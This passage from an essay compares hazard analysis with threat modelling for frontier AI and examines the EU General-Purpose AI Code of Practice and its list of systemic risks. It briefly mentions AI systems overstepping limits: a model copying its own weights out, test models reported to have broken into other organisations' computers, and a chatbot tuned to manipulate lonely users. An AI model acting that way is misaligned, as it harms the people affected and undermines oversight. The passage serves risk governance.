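Assessors then trace routes to harm forward from the system's aspects and backward from the harms. They estimate likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as factors of ten, because no failure records exist to support finer estimates. They record their assumptions, and a workbook combines the estimates into a report card. The classification gives a reviewer something to check the analysis against, much as a parts list does in FMEA. But it covers only a sample of the possible hazards, and Wisakanto and colleagues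 acknowledge that no current method can guarantee safety. Jackson and colleagues call the approach "robust and defensible", but their judgement is not independent, because Wisakanto is one of them.

Chin breaks six catastrophic risks into a hazard, an event and a consequence, then draws a route between them. Here are four of the six:

| Risk | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | A model with CBRN capabilities | Someone releases a CBRN agent | Mass injury and death |
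| Gradual loss of control | AIs with general capabilities | AI displaces human labour | People lose their autonomy |
| Environmental | Energy-hungry data centres | Greater use of carbon-intensive energy | Environmental harm |
| Geopolitical | Unstable relations between countries | Almost any trigger | Conflict and war |

The format suits weapons better than politics, where "almost any trigger" is too broad to help an analyst much. Chin's more useful idea is to describe every risk along seven dimensions. These include whether anyone intends the harm, whether the AI succeeds or fails at its task, whether one agent or many are involved, and whether the harm follows directly or through a chain of social effects.

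Chin chose CBRN weapons, cyberattack and sudden loss of control because developers usually test for them. In his ratings, all three involve a competent AI, a single agent and a direct route to harm. A developer could quickly check its own list in the same way. If all the entries have similar ratings on most of the seven dimensions, the staff have probably searched too narrowly. The dimensions allow 192 combinations, which a team could go through much as a HAZOP team goes through guide words.

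Chin did not do that. He picked the six risks because people often discuss them, and he says that neither the risks nor the routes are exhaustive. Some ratings are also doubtful. For example, he classes the harm from CBRN weapons as mostly confined to those directly involved, which is hard to reconcile with a pandemic.

### Putting numbers on the scenarios

SaferAI, which scored the developers' frameworks, has gone furthest in quantifying risk. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), by Murray and colleagues, sets out how to choose representative scenarios and estimate the damage from each with and without AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. In its models, AI can change the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance of success at each step, and the damage.

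An invented example shows why separating these factors helps. Suppose 20 gangs each attempt five ransomware attacks a year, locking a company's files and demanding payment. One attempt in ten succeeds, and each success costs $200,000. The expected damage is 20 × 5 × 0.1 × $200,000, or $2 million a year. If AI raises the figures to 30 gangs, eight attempts, a 15% success rate and $250,000, the damage comes to $9 million a year. No single figure rises by more than 60%, but the total is 4.5 times as large.

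The real models use ranges instead of single numbers. Experts look at an AI model's results on hacking tests and estimate how much its hacking ability would help at each step. The researchers also had language models play the part of experts, which is cheaper but means using AI to judge the danger of AI. The researchers caution that the results are not a forecast.

These models can show a company where a safeguard would do the most good, but they are much less useful for finding dangers that nobody has modelled. For example, if an AI agent deployed to defend a hospital's network locked out the doctors by mistake, the ransomware figures would not include the damage.

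Jackson and colleagues, whose paper grew out of a workshop with 22 experts, acknowledge that nobody has an objective test of whether a set of scenarios is sufficient, even in cybersecurity, where good catalogues of attacks exist. Many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on the total risk. A lower bound is enough to compare two safeguards against the same attack, but a developer that wants to show a risk is below some limit needs an upper bound. Even the lower bound is valid only if the estimates for the listed scenarios are not too high, and no AI catastrophe has happened to check them against.

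Most risk models also treat their inputs as independent, although an AI system that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too. Ten inputs form 45 pairs that might be related, so correcting this properly takes a lot of work. Some of the experts doubted that more detail was worth having while the data were so poor. A developer with limited time might learn more by looking for a fourth cause than by refining the probabilities of the three it has already identified.

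### What would make a threat model count

A threat model counts as a hazard analysis when its causes come from a description of the system and its use rather than from the staff's imagination. Working top-down is not enough to make it one, and it can qualify without numbers.

The developer worried about its weights could start by listing every place where a copy is stored or passes through, including the training computers, the backups and the cloud companies that run the model for customers. For each place, the staff would ask how an outsider, an employee or the model itself could deliberately get a copy out, and how one could get out by accident. The backup program would come up because backups are on the list, so nobody would have to think of it unprompted. The staff could stop once they had asked every question about every place, and a reviewer could check whether they had missed any.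 They would also record which routes they had dismissed and why, and which safeguard or test covered each of the others.

They could still miss a copy they didn't know existed. But a reviewer could find that mistake by comparing the list with the company's records, which is much easier than guessing what a committee failed to think of.

This procedure finds causes for an outcome that someone has already named. However carefully the staff trace how weights could escape, they won't discover that the model gives patients bad advice. People outside the company therefore need a say in which outcomes the analysis starts from, and the company should publish the ones it decides to leave out.

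Clymer and colleagues' framework comes fairly close to this standard. It has the description, the branching and a step for interactions, and mainly needs a way to look for accidents and a wider choice of outcomes. The developers' published frameworks are further from it, since they give capabilities and thresholds with at most a few scenarios to explain them. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the list came from a proper analysis.

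## The argument that general-purpose models have no defined context

A developer could agree that hazard analysis starts from a description of a system and its use, then object that nobody can write one for a general-purpose model. The pharmacy chain knows what its assistant is for. The company that supplies the model also serves programmers, novelists, lawyers and schoolchildren, and it can't know what they will ask next year. In steps, the argument is:

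1. Hazard analysis needs a defined use.
2. A general-purpose model has no defined use.
3. The developer must therefore find hazards by imagining serious outcomes and working back to the abilities that would make them possible.

The conclusion follows only if the developer has no other way to describe the model's use. The developer could, for example, restrict what the model is for or study what people already do with it.

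### Who makes the argument

Buhl and colleagues come close to this argument when they write that safety cases for frontier AI will tend to have a broad scope, which makes it "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario individually. They add that many known techniques are difficult to apply to a system that is both opaque and general-purpose. But they also suggest that developers could write safety cases for specific applications instead of a general release, or that methods might improve enough to cope with a broad scope. Their claim that the assessment is difficult is much weaker than a claim that only threat modelling can do it.

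Researchers at GovAI and what is now the UK's AI Security Institute take a position closer to the engineers'. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) say that a complete safety case, covering every risk over a model's life, does not seem feasible today, and their template covers only cyberattack. However, to show that a developer's list of risk domains is complete, they suggest outside assessments or a hazard analysis such as STPA or FMEA, even though hazard analysis could not do this if the argument were right. This suggestion takes up one sentence, in a part of the template that they mark as outside the paper's scope, and they don't explain how a developer would carry it out. They also say that a real safety case should specify the deployment further, including whether the release is staged and whether people can download the model.

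The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the leading developers, has published guidance on capability thresholds. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) lists this guidance among proposals to make thresholds more robust with numerical risk tiers and modelled scenarios. Advice to model scenarios doesn't rule out a hazard analysis. Mylius reports that developers' frameworks mention expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, with no systematic method for identifying hazards. This account of current practice doesn't explain why developers couldn't use such a method.

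The more modest claim that threat modelling is the best first step is easier to defend. A company with few specialists and a release in six weeks should check whether its model can help make a pathogen before it checks whether the model handles scheduling conflicts tactfully. Goemans and colleagues also suggest a shortcut, which is to start with the "easiest" threat models, meaning those that need the least sophisticated abilities. They think a model that can't help a non-expert attack critical infrastructure is unlikely to pose other serious cyber risks.

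The shortcut saves a lot of work while models fail the easy tests, but it can't be used once they pass. OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical for cyberattack in September 2026, so the shortcut no longer applies to hacking for at least one model. A developer that defends its short list of threat models as a first step should also be able to say what the second step is and when it will happen.

### Where the argument is strong

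The argument is most convincing for deliberate misuse, because users choose the context. A nurse, a frightened parent and a poisoner might all ask the model, in the same words, how much of a heart medicine is fatal.

Every product built on a model can also carry the model's dangerous abilities. Suppose a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and 10,000 businesses have built products on it. If each product has a one-in-a-million chance per year of giving somebody that help, the total risk is about 1 in 100 a year. The pharmacy chain would reasonably ignore its own small share, which has nothing to do with selling medicines, and so would the other 9,999 businesses. Only the developer can see the total, and it can test for the ability once, before anyone builds a product.

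A developer that lets people download its model may never learn what products they build with it. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer can't effectively withdraw an open model, because others can copy and share it, so a safety case for one may need more foresight.

Repeating a hazard analysis for every product would also be an enormous job. Suppose a HAZOP team divides one product into 12 flows, considers four properties of each flow (content, amount, timing and recipient), and applies seven guide words to each property. That makes 12 × 4 × 7 = 336 deviations. If five people spend five minutes together on each deviation, the analysis takes 28 hours, or 140 person-hours. Ten thousand such products would take 1.4 million person-hours, roughly a year's work for 875 people. A new version of the model could make much of this analysis outdated.

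That work can be divided among companies, however. If each business analyses its own product, it needs 140 hours, or about a month of one person's time. A pharmacy chain can afford to pay for a month's work on a product that gives advice about dangerous drugs.

A model's flaws, like its abilities, can appear in every product built on it. If a model tends to treat every tablet as a daily one, the same mistake can appear in the pharmacy's assistant, a hospital's discharge letters and an app for carers. Each business might see one odd answer and put it down to chance. By the developers' own reasoning, the company that built the model should look for such flaws centrally, yet most of the dangers on their lists are abilities. Their argument for testing the model itself is therefore also a good reason to add such flaws to those lists.

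### Systems that a developer can already describe

The second premise is about a model, but people use models through products. A developer may offer the same model through a chat app, a programming interface for businesses and a coding agent, and also run it internally to do research. For each of these, the developer decides who can get an account, what tools the model can use, what the company records and who responds to an alarm.

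Buhl and colleagues give a short description of this kind in their illustrative safety case. Anyone with a free online account can reach the model through a programming interface. An AI assistant watches for suspected violations of the usage policy and reports them to a member of staff. The description does not mention what anyone uses the model for, but it is enough to start an STPA. Suppose the staff member can suspend an account:

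| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| Withheld | The staff member does not suspend a user who is collecting instructions for a weapon in small pieces |
| Given | The staff member suspends a hospital's account because a nurse asked about poisons, and the hospital's software stops working |
| Wrong time or order | The staff member suspends a fraudster on Monday, after a weekend in which the fraudster emailed thousands of people |
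| Wrong duration | The suspension ends in effect after a minute, because the user opens another free account |

The last row follows from the words "free online account". Suspending an account is nearly useless if a new one is free, and an analyst can see that without a list of everything users might want. The first premise is therefore too broad. A HAZOP needs a stated intent for each flow, but an STPA mainly requires knowing who controls what, and the developer knows that about its own safeguards. It knows even more about the agents it runs internally, which Mylius, and Carlucci and colleagues, have already analysed from outside.

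This kind of analysis finds weak safeguards against losses that somebody has named, but it is less likely to reveal others, such as lonely users coming to depend on the chatbot.

Ziosi and colleagues sort open problems by type. One type is companies' failure to apply methods that people already agree on. This includes failing to consider unintended uses and foreseeable misuse, and failing to look beyond a model's abilities to how a company deploys it and how people interact with it. They class other problems as real challenges to established risk management, including where to draw the boundary around a model that many businesses reuse, and how to anticipate harm that appears only after others have built on it. They also accept that a model's complexity and general purpose can make methods such as HAZOP and FMEA harder to apply.

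Twenty-nine people wrote the paper, including Chin, Wisakanto and Murray, who have each proposed their own methods. Not all 29 necessarily endorse every part, but the sorting seems right. Nobody knows how to analyse a whole supply chain, but that doesn't excuse a developer from analysing its own chat app.

### Defining the domain first

The engineer Heidy Khlaaf accepts the second premise but draws the opposite conclusion. Khlaaf (2023) argues in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* that evaluating the risk of a general model without a defined use is "intractable" because there are too many applications. Khlaaf concludes that the developer should define the intended uses first and assess each one separately.

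Khlaaf bases her approach to defining a system's context on the *operational design domain*, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions in which a car is supposed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may not be safe on city streets or in snow. Aviation regulators likewise approve a particular design against particular requirements, and have no certificate for a "generic" vehicle. She thinks it would be unproductive to insist on working out how to evaluate a model for every conceivable task before doing anything else.

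Khlaaf lists five categories for describing an AI system's domain: the area of application (with 17 examples, such as law and health), the people involved, the parts and interfaces through which harm could arise, protected characteristics such as age and disability, and the organisation's assets. Assessors have to consider every entry, even one that doesn't look like a risk. For the pharmacy assistant, the entry for language could lead them to a serious hazard. A patient who reads Spanish better than English might read the "once" in "once a week" as the Spanish word for eleven.

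Khlaaf also objects to borrowing threat modelling from computer security, which uses it to protect a system from its surroundings, whereas safety engineers want to protect the surroundings from the system. She would treat threats as one kind of hazard within a wider safety assessment. Her paper came out nine months before OpenAI's first framework and mostly criticised security practices such as scoring software vulnerabilities, so it is not a direct criticism of the developers' present threat models. Trail of Bits, the security firm that published the paper, made the same case to the US government later that year, writing that there can be no AI accountability or regulation without a defined context (Trail of Bits, 2023).

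A defined domain is useful only if something keeps the system inside it. A carmaker can design a car so that its self-driving mode starts only on motorways. Instructions telling a chatbot to discuss only medicines are a much weaker restriction, because a determined user may persuade the model to ignore them and someone who has stolen the model can delete them. Defining a domain therefore deals better with accidents than with deliberate misuse, where the argument that a model's abilities carry over between contexts still holds.

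Ordinary users can also use a model outside its declared domain without meaning harm. If a developer declares that its general chat app is not for medical advice, people will still ask it about their medicines. Buhl and colleagues give medical diagnosis as an example of a use that a safety case might exclude, and note that the developer may then have to explain how it will prevent that use. A disclaimer probably isn't enough if the app still answers medical questions.

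Restricting every model to approved uses would also sacrifice much of the value of general models, which comes from uses that nobody planned. Buhl and colleagues argue that a wide scope benefits both developers and society where developers can assure safety across it. A safety-critical system is usually defined as one whose failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment, and Feakins and colleagues say that frontier AI meets this definition in some deployments. As a compromise, a regulator could require a defined domain and a full hazard analysis for those deployments, and much less for an app that suggests recipes. The full requirements would apply to health questions in a general chat app, even though nobody sold the app as a medical product.

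Khlaaf and Myers West are stricter about weapons and critical infrastructure, where they hold that systems built on general-purpose models must meet the same established risk limits as any others. A company that can't say what its model will do in a power station would then have no basis for calling it safe there. The developers treat the second premise as a reason to use a different method, but under this rule it would be a reason to withhold approval.

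### Assuming a context and passing it on

Like the developer of a general-purpose model, a firm that designs a chip for car braking systems may not know where its product will be used. The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, lets the firm develop the chip as a "safety element out of context". The firm assumes a context, works out what the chip must do to be safe in it, and records its assumptions. The carmaker then checks whether they hold for its car. If one doesn't, the chip, the car or the safety argument has to change.

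A model developer could do the same for its business customers. Here are three assumptions that it might send to the pharmacy chain:

| The developer's assumption | What the pharmacy chain finds |
|---|---|
| A person reviews any advice about high-risk medicines before a patient sees it | False: the assistant answers patients directly |
| The records that the model receives are up to date | False: the database copies changes overnight |
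| The customer repeats its own tests before adopting a new version | True only if the developer gives enough notice |

The second row would reveal the danger of an out-of-date dose. The developer could write the assumption without having heard of this pharmacy, because it only needs to know that its model usually treats the records it receives as correct.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) explains how to use a structured safety argument to check that a manufacturer has considered the concrete setting and that its supplier has considered how the manufacturer will integrate the component. In the pharmacy example, an outside assessor could ask the developer why it chose those three assumptions and ask the chain for evidence about each.

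The comparison with car parts has weak points. A brake chip has a specification, so the carmaker knows what the supplier is promising. Khlaaf points out that the design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so a developer can't make the same kind of promise. Ziosi and colleagues add that the line between supplier and user is blurred, since customers often retrain a model for their own purposes, and that there is no standard way to list who is responsible for what at each connection. Without one, developers could end up listing disclaimers instead of useful assumptions, which a customer can check and find to be false. For example, "The customer is responsible for all medical uses" moves the blame to the pharmacy without giving it any information.

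A developer that runs its own chat app also has nobody to pass the assumptions to. It fills the roles of both chip supplier and carmaker, so it has to check the assumptions itself.

### Records of what people do

The second premise was more accurate when general chatbots were new. By 2025, OpenAI could estimate how many ChatGPT users showed signs of suicidal planning in a given week. A company that can measure something so rare can also measure how many people ask about medicines, debts or divorce. Most of the same people will use the next model, so its developer can describe much of its use before release.

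Records of this kind can show which uses deserve a hazard analysis. Ziosi and colleagues mention an idea from the US standards agency NIST called "use-case profiles", which are guidance for particular sectors such as finance and health care. A developer could group its conversations into perhaps 50 common uses and write an intent for each. For questions about medicines, the intent might be that the model tells users when they need a pharmacist and never guesses at a dose. Analysts could then apply HAZOP's guide words, which describe ways of deviating from a stated intent.

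Past use is a poor guide to abilities that no earlier model had, people who hide what they are doing, and products whose conversations the developer has agreed not to read. Threat modelling remains the better tool for the first two. Buhl and colleagues also want developers to keep tracking what happens after release, and to update the safety case when people use the system in unexpected ways.

A conversation log also doesn't record what the person does afterward. A log of the sepsis alerts that Rismani, Dobbe and Moon studied would not show whether the hospital required doctors to act on them. Safety depends on how the hospital uses the software as well as on the software itself, so developers need to talk to some of the people who use their models as well as count their questions.

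### Whether language models make mass analysis affordable

If cost is the main obstacle, a language model could do much of the analysis. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* says that cost, not value, limits the use of STPA, and describes a tool intended to reduce that cost. The tool creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action. A language model must fill each slot with a dangerous context or a reason why none applies, so the model can't skip a slot, although it can fill one badly.

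Models from five suppliers produced stable analyses under fixed settings, with between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, but the analyses were hard to compare. An early version of the tool reported total disagreement between two models because they had given the same controllers different names. Its replacement, which looks for shared words, still undercounted matches by 43 to 61 percentage points compared with a method based on meaning.

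The quality of the analysis depended heavily on the model. The researchers had derived eight rules for managing AI-assisted safety tools, and had the tool analyse its own design to see whether it would produce the same rules. A strong pair of models recovered all eight, while a weaker pair recovered three. The software counted a rule as recovered if the text matched certain word patterns, which is a weak test of whether an engineer would find the analysis useful. An early jump to full coverage disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment under stricter conditions. They deserve credit for reporting this, but a company that had run the tool only once would have believed the first result.

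People would still have to check the output. If a language model wrote one scenario for each of the 3.36 million deviations, and only 19 to 37% were valid, as in the 2026 HAZOP experiment, between 2.1 and 2.7 million would be worthless. A person who spent two minutes on each would need 112,000 hours to sort them. Analysing 50 typical products by hand would take far less time:

| Approach | Deviations | Hours of work | Years of one person's work |
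|---|---|---|---|
| Teams analyse all 10,000 products | 3.36 million | 1.4 million | 875 |
| A language model drafts every analysis and one person checks it | 3.36 million | 112,000 | 70 |
| Teams analyse 50 typical products | 16,800 | 7,000 | About 4 |

Four years of one person's work is a small expense for a company that trains frontier models. Each business would then compare its own product with the nearest typical one and analyse the differences, such as a database that updates overnight. A language model could help by suggesting differences to check, and a bad suggestion would waste only a few minutes. A business whose product is too unusual to have a close match would need its own analysis.

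Anyone who uses a language model for the hazard analysis should choose one from a different supplier, because a model that treats every tablet as a daily one may also leave the weekly tablet out.

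## The EU code's fixed risk list and open-ended risk search

The European Union expects developers to describe how people use a general-purpose model and to look for dangers beyond weapons, hacking and loss of control. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, combines a fixed list of four risks with an open-ended search for others. A company that follows the code must assess the four listed risks, but it largely decides for itself whether the search has found any others.

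### What the AI Act means by systemic risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A provider is a company that develops a model and puts it on the market. Article 55 requires these providers to test their models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from attackers. The duties apply to models with "high-impact capabilities", which match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. The act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (individual calculations).

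In Article 3(65), the European Union defines a systemic risk by three conditions:

- The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities.
- It has a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It can spread at scale across the value chain, for example from a model into the products that other companies build on it.

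Unlike the Californian and New York laws, the definition sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single incident. A harm that affects people one at a time can therefore count if it affects enough of them. *Recital 110*, in the EU act's preamble, gives examples such as major accidents, damage to democratic processes and the spread of discriminatory content, and states that systemic risks grow with a model's capabilities and reach.

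But the first condition could let a company exclude even a harm that affects many people. If a basic chatbot could also cause the harm, the company can argue that it isn't specific to the most advanced models.

The code is a voluntary way for providers to show that they comply with the act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on systemic risk and a statement by the independent experts who led the drafting. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, but the text of the code is official.

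### The procedure in Measures 2.1 and 2.2

Companies that sign the code commit to "a structured process" for identifying systemic risks. It has five steps:

1. **Compile candidates (Measure 2.1, point (1)(a)).** The company lists risks that could come from its model and be systemic. It works from five types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights, and society as a whole. It must also draw on a set of examples that includes major accidents, public mental health, privacy, non-human welfare and concentration of power. Its information should come from general research, monitoring of the model in use, past incidents and near misses, and anything relevant from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules.
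2. **Analyse them (point (1)(b)).** The company considers the nature of each risk, using Appendix 1.2, and its possible sources, using Appendix 1.3. The sources include 14 capabilities, such as long-range planning, and 10 propensities, such as discriminatory bias. Another 13 concern the model's setting, such as how many people use it and how closely humans oversee it.
3. **Decide which are systemic (point (1)(c)).** The company makes this judgement on the basis of its analysis.
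4. **Add the specified risks (point (2)).** Appendix 1.4 names them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.
5. **Write scenarios (Measure 2.2).** For every risk from steps 3 and 4, the company describes how it might come about. The scenarios must be "appropriate" in number and detail.

A company can't leave out a specified risk by arguing that its model is too weak to matter. It has to analyze the risk first, and may then conclude that the risk is low. It can dismiss any other risk at step 3.

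That decision matters because a company can drop a candidate risk in a paragraph but must do much more work on each risk that passes. It must gather information about the risk (Measure 3.1), test the model (3.2), model the routes to harm (3.3), estimate probability and severity (3.4), and monitor the risk after release (3.5). It must then decide whether the risk is acceptable (4.1), and may proceed with the model only if it is (4.2).

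The search covers more than most developers' own frameworks do. The sources of risk it considers include unreliable performance and a tendency to make things up, so a company has to examine its model's weaknesses as well as its strengths. It also has to consider the people and software around the model.

The code's appendix still falls short of a hazard analysis. A company could work through it as a HAZOP team does, by considering each of the 37 sources against each of the five types of risk. This would give 185 combinations. For example, considering "lack of performance reliability" with "risks to public health" might lead someone to identify the risk of a model treating a weekly tablet as a daily one. The code doesn't require this, so a company can read through the appendix, write down what comes to mind and still claim to have followed a process.

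The search also doesn't have to start from a description of the model's use, although the company must write one anyway. Before release, the company sends the AI Office a Model Report. Measure 7.1 requires the report to describe how people have used the model and how the company expects them to use it, and Measure 7.3 requires it to include the company's assumptions about how others will build the model into their systems. A developer that can write this for a regulator can hardly claim that a general-purpose model's uses can't be described. It could also write the description first and use it to search for risks.

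### Emotional dependence as a test case

Suppose a provider's chatbot has 100 million users in Europe, and some rely on it for company so heavily that they withdraw from other people. None of the four specified risks clearly covers this.

The company would have trouble leaving this risk off the list of candidates. Public mental health is among the examples the company must draw on, and Measure 3.1 suggests surveys and consultations about effects on people, including vulnerable groups. A large provider may also have its own figures. OpenAI, for example, has estimated how many of its users showed heightened attachment to ChatGPT.

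At the next step, the company compares the risk with three "essential characteristics" in Appendix 1.2.1, which restate the act's definition. It could argue either way on each:

| Essential characteristic | A reason to admit the risk | A reason to drop it |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Better models can follow a long conversation, sound more natural and persuade more effectively | People also become attached to companion apps that run on small, old models |
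| Significant impact on the EU market | If one user in 1,000 became seriously dependent, that would be 100,000 people | Many of them might have been just as isolated without the chatbot |
| Can spread at scale across the value chain | Toys, tutors and companion apps built on the model may share its manner | The trouble comes from the provider's own app, with its memory and voice, and other companies' products lack these |

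The first row offers the easiest grounds for excluding a risk. On a strict reading, a risk is specific to high-impact capabilities only if weaker models don't pose it at all. The experts who led the drafting gave this reading some support when they asked the Commission to make clear that the duties apply only to risks "specific to the frontier of capabilities". They asked partly because they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and feared that the act's computing threshold would soon cover hundreds of models.

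But the strict reading would exclude too much. Cyber offence and harmful manipulation are on the fixed list because a capable model could make them much easier or more damaging, even though people wrote malicious software and propaganda long before advanced AI. The same test seems fair for dependence. To apply it, a company could randomly assign volunteers an older or a newer model for three months, then compare how much time each group spends with other people. If the newer model made no difference, the company would have a good reason to drop the risk.

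Appendix 1.2.2 lists six further characteristics that count towards a risk being systemic, but gives no rule for weighing them. Dependence clearly fits one, since it grows with the number of users. It fits others less well, such as arising too fast for safeguards to keep up, because dependence usually builds over months, although a single update can make a chatbot warmer towards everyone overnight.

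The company could also classify dependence as harmful manipulation. The code's definition covers the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", particularly over several turns of conversation and where people can't reasonably detect it. A chatbot deliberately tuned to keep lonely people talking might qualify. But most dependence can arise without a strategy, and a team looking for propagandists will write scenarios about elections. The company would then have listed dependence as a risk without examining it.

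If the company lists dependence as a separate risk, it has to write at least one scenario for it. The scenario might describe a model trained on users' ratings that becomes more and more agreeable. People who live alone start talking to it for hours each evening. A year later the company retires the model, and thousands of them lose, on the same day, what they regard as a friend. No test of a new model would reveal this hazard, because the harm comes from withdrawing the old one.

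The company then needs a criterion for how much dependence is acceptable. Measure 4.1 normally calls for tiers based on a model's capabilities, which work better for hacking than for loneliness. For risks outside the fixed list, it allows "other appropriate" criteria where tiers don't work. For example, the company could commit to holding back an update if heavy users in a trial became more isolated than similar users of the old version. Unlike OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the code therefore doesn't exclude a risk just because no capability test suits it.

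### What happens to a rejected risk

If the company drops dependence as a risk, people outside it may never find out. Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to describe the search and to justify the risks that the company identified, but it doesn't explicitly require a list of the ones it rejected. Under Measure 10.1, the company must record "key decisions" in its risk assessment and give the records to the AI Office on request. But Measure 10.2 requires the company to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and these need only describe the results at a high level.

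The code gives companies some occasions to reconsider a risk they rejected. A company must generally update the report on its most capable models every six months, and sooner if the way people use a model changes materially or a serious incident occurs.

The threshold for reporting an incident is much lower than the American severity cutoffs. Under Measure 9.3, a company that knows or reasonably suspects that its model directly or indirectly led to one person's death must report it within 10 days of becoming aware of the model's involvement. For serious harm to someone's mental or physical health, the deadline is 15 days. The company must also consider these incidents when it next compiles its list of candidate risks, so one suicide could put dependence back on the list.

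This works only if the company hears about the death and suspects a connection. If a user slowly stops seeing friends, that probably won't lead to an incident report.

### How the fixed list shrank to four

The first draft of the code, in November 2024, named six systemic risks: the present four, automated AI research and large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, only those four were compulsory, and discrimination was among the risks that companies could consider adding.

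Automated AI research remains in the final text as one of the capabilities that can be a source of risk, and the definition of loss of control mentions models that create or improve other models. Discrimination was removed more completely, because no specified risk replaced it.

Civil-society groups objected that companies could now treat fundamental rights as optional. Several members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act made the same complaint to the Commission, arguing that a code of practice should not narrow a law that legislators had agreed. Technology companies mostly pushed for fewer obligations. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contained 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten.

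The critics got part of what they wanted. Every signatory must now consider five types of risk, one of which is risk to fundamental rights. The code lists non-discrimination among its examples and discriminatory bias among the sources of risk. But a program that sorts job applications can be biased without using a frontier model, so a company can drop discrimination from its analysis for the same reason as emotional dependence, by arguing that weaker models also pose the risk.

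Other EU laws already deal with discrimination and privacy, so there is a reasonable argument for keeping the compulsory list short. But those laws mostly apply to the business that uses a biased program, not to its developer, which is better placed to notice a bias that affects thousands of businesses using the same program.

### What signatories have published

According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant providers have signed the code and are implementing it. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Companies can sign individual chapters, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, claiming that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act. Companies that don't sign must still obey the act and show in some other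 way that they do.

OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers the four specified risks. In *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*, Daws (2026) reported in July that the company had also explained how its wider safety work fits the code. Some developers list other dangers. Cohere and NVIDIA, for example, both include unlawful discrimination, but they published their frameworks before the code was final, so the code's open-ended risk search can't be why they included it.

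There is no public evidence that the open-ended search has added a fifth risk to any company's list. The search may have added risks that were not made public, since the AI Office receives the full Model Reports and the public sees at most a summary. The lack of evidence also doesn't show that companies skipped the search, because a company might have searched in good faith and found nothing else that met the act's definition.

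METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can copy, is based mainly on the code and shows how the search might look in practice. The four specified risks are "always selected". The developer then chooses others according to whether they stem from advanced capabilities, could affect society at scale, and have features such as speed or difficulty of remedy.

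The template makes an important improvement on the code by committing the developer to publish in its model cards (also called system cards) which risks it considered and why it included or excluded each one. A reader could then see that a company had excluded emotional dependence from its list of risks, and could dispute the reason.

In other respects it is narrower. Its examples of risks to consider leave out public mental health, so a company that copied them might not think of dependence. It also narrows one of the specified risks, because its proposed weapons tier covers only chemical and biological weapons that could kill more than 100 people. METR excludes radiological weapons because it expects them to kill relatively few people, and nuclear weapons because the materials are so hard to get. Both reasons are sensible, but a minimum number of deaths is the kind of severity cutoff that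 the AI Act left out.

The template gives detailed tiers for cyber offence, weapons and loss of control. For cyber offence, one tier begins when a model succeeds half the time on hacking problems that would take a typical human expert eight hours. The section on harmful manipulation has only a placeholder for its tier, and OpenAI's framework has no tiers for manipulation either. If experts struggle to set a limit for a risk that the code names and defines, a company is unlikely to choose to set one for a risk that it could drop.

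METR warns that the template may not fully comply with the code and isn't necessarily what METR considers a good framework. The AI Office could reasonably expect more from a company that used the template.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information or access to a model, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover. It still calls discussions with companies its "first tool of choice".

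The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August, after models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety, security, independent testing and monitoring after release, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, about copyright and training data. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

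The Commission did not name the recipients. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that they included OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. A request for information is not a finding that a company broke the law, and legal experts disagree about whether the act applies to those incidents.

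The subjects that the Commission has made public do not include the search for unlisted risks. This is understandable, since the break-ins involved hacking and a possible loss of control, which are both on the fixed list. When the powers took effect, the Commission's examples of large-scale dangers were CBRN threats, loss of control, cyberattacks and risks to fundamental rights, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Risks to fundamental rights are not on the fixed list, so their inclusion suggests that the Commission thinks the law covers more than the listed risks.

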